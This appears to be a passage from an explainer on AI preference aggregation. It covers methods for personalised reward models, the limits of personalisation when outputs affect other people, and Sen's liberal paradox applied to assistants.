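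Developers rarely have enough data to train a separate reward model for each person. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common components from everyone's data, then estimate each user's mix of them from a few choices. Other methods train one reward model for each group of similar users, or a small set of reward models that together reproduce the divisions in people's preferences. The system can then show a user several responses, use the reward model that fits the user best, or draw a reward model at random. The random draw is similar to the mixtures of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices.

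Personalisation works only if one person's output doesn't affect others. A hospital can't follow each patient's own ranking of who should get a single kidney, and a user wanting help to harass a neighbour doesn't settle whether an assistant should provide it. Personalised models can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

People may also have preferences about what other people's assistants say. In Sen's original example, two people each cared about whether the other read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If developers of personalised models count such preferences, a similar conflict can arise between individual rights and unanimous preferences. Developers can avoid it by letting each user decide about private outputs, even when everyone would prefer a different arrangement. Limits on all assistants, such as a ban on helping with violence, remain a collective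 decision, and developers who base them on people's rankings still need an aggregation rule.
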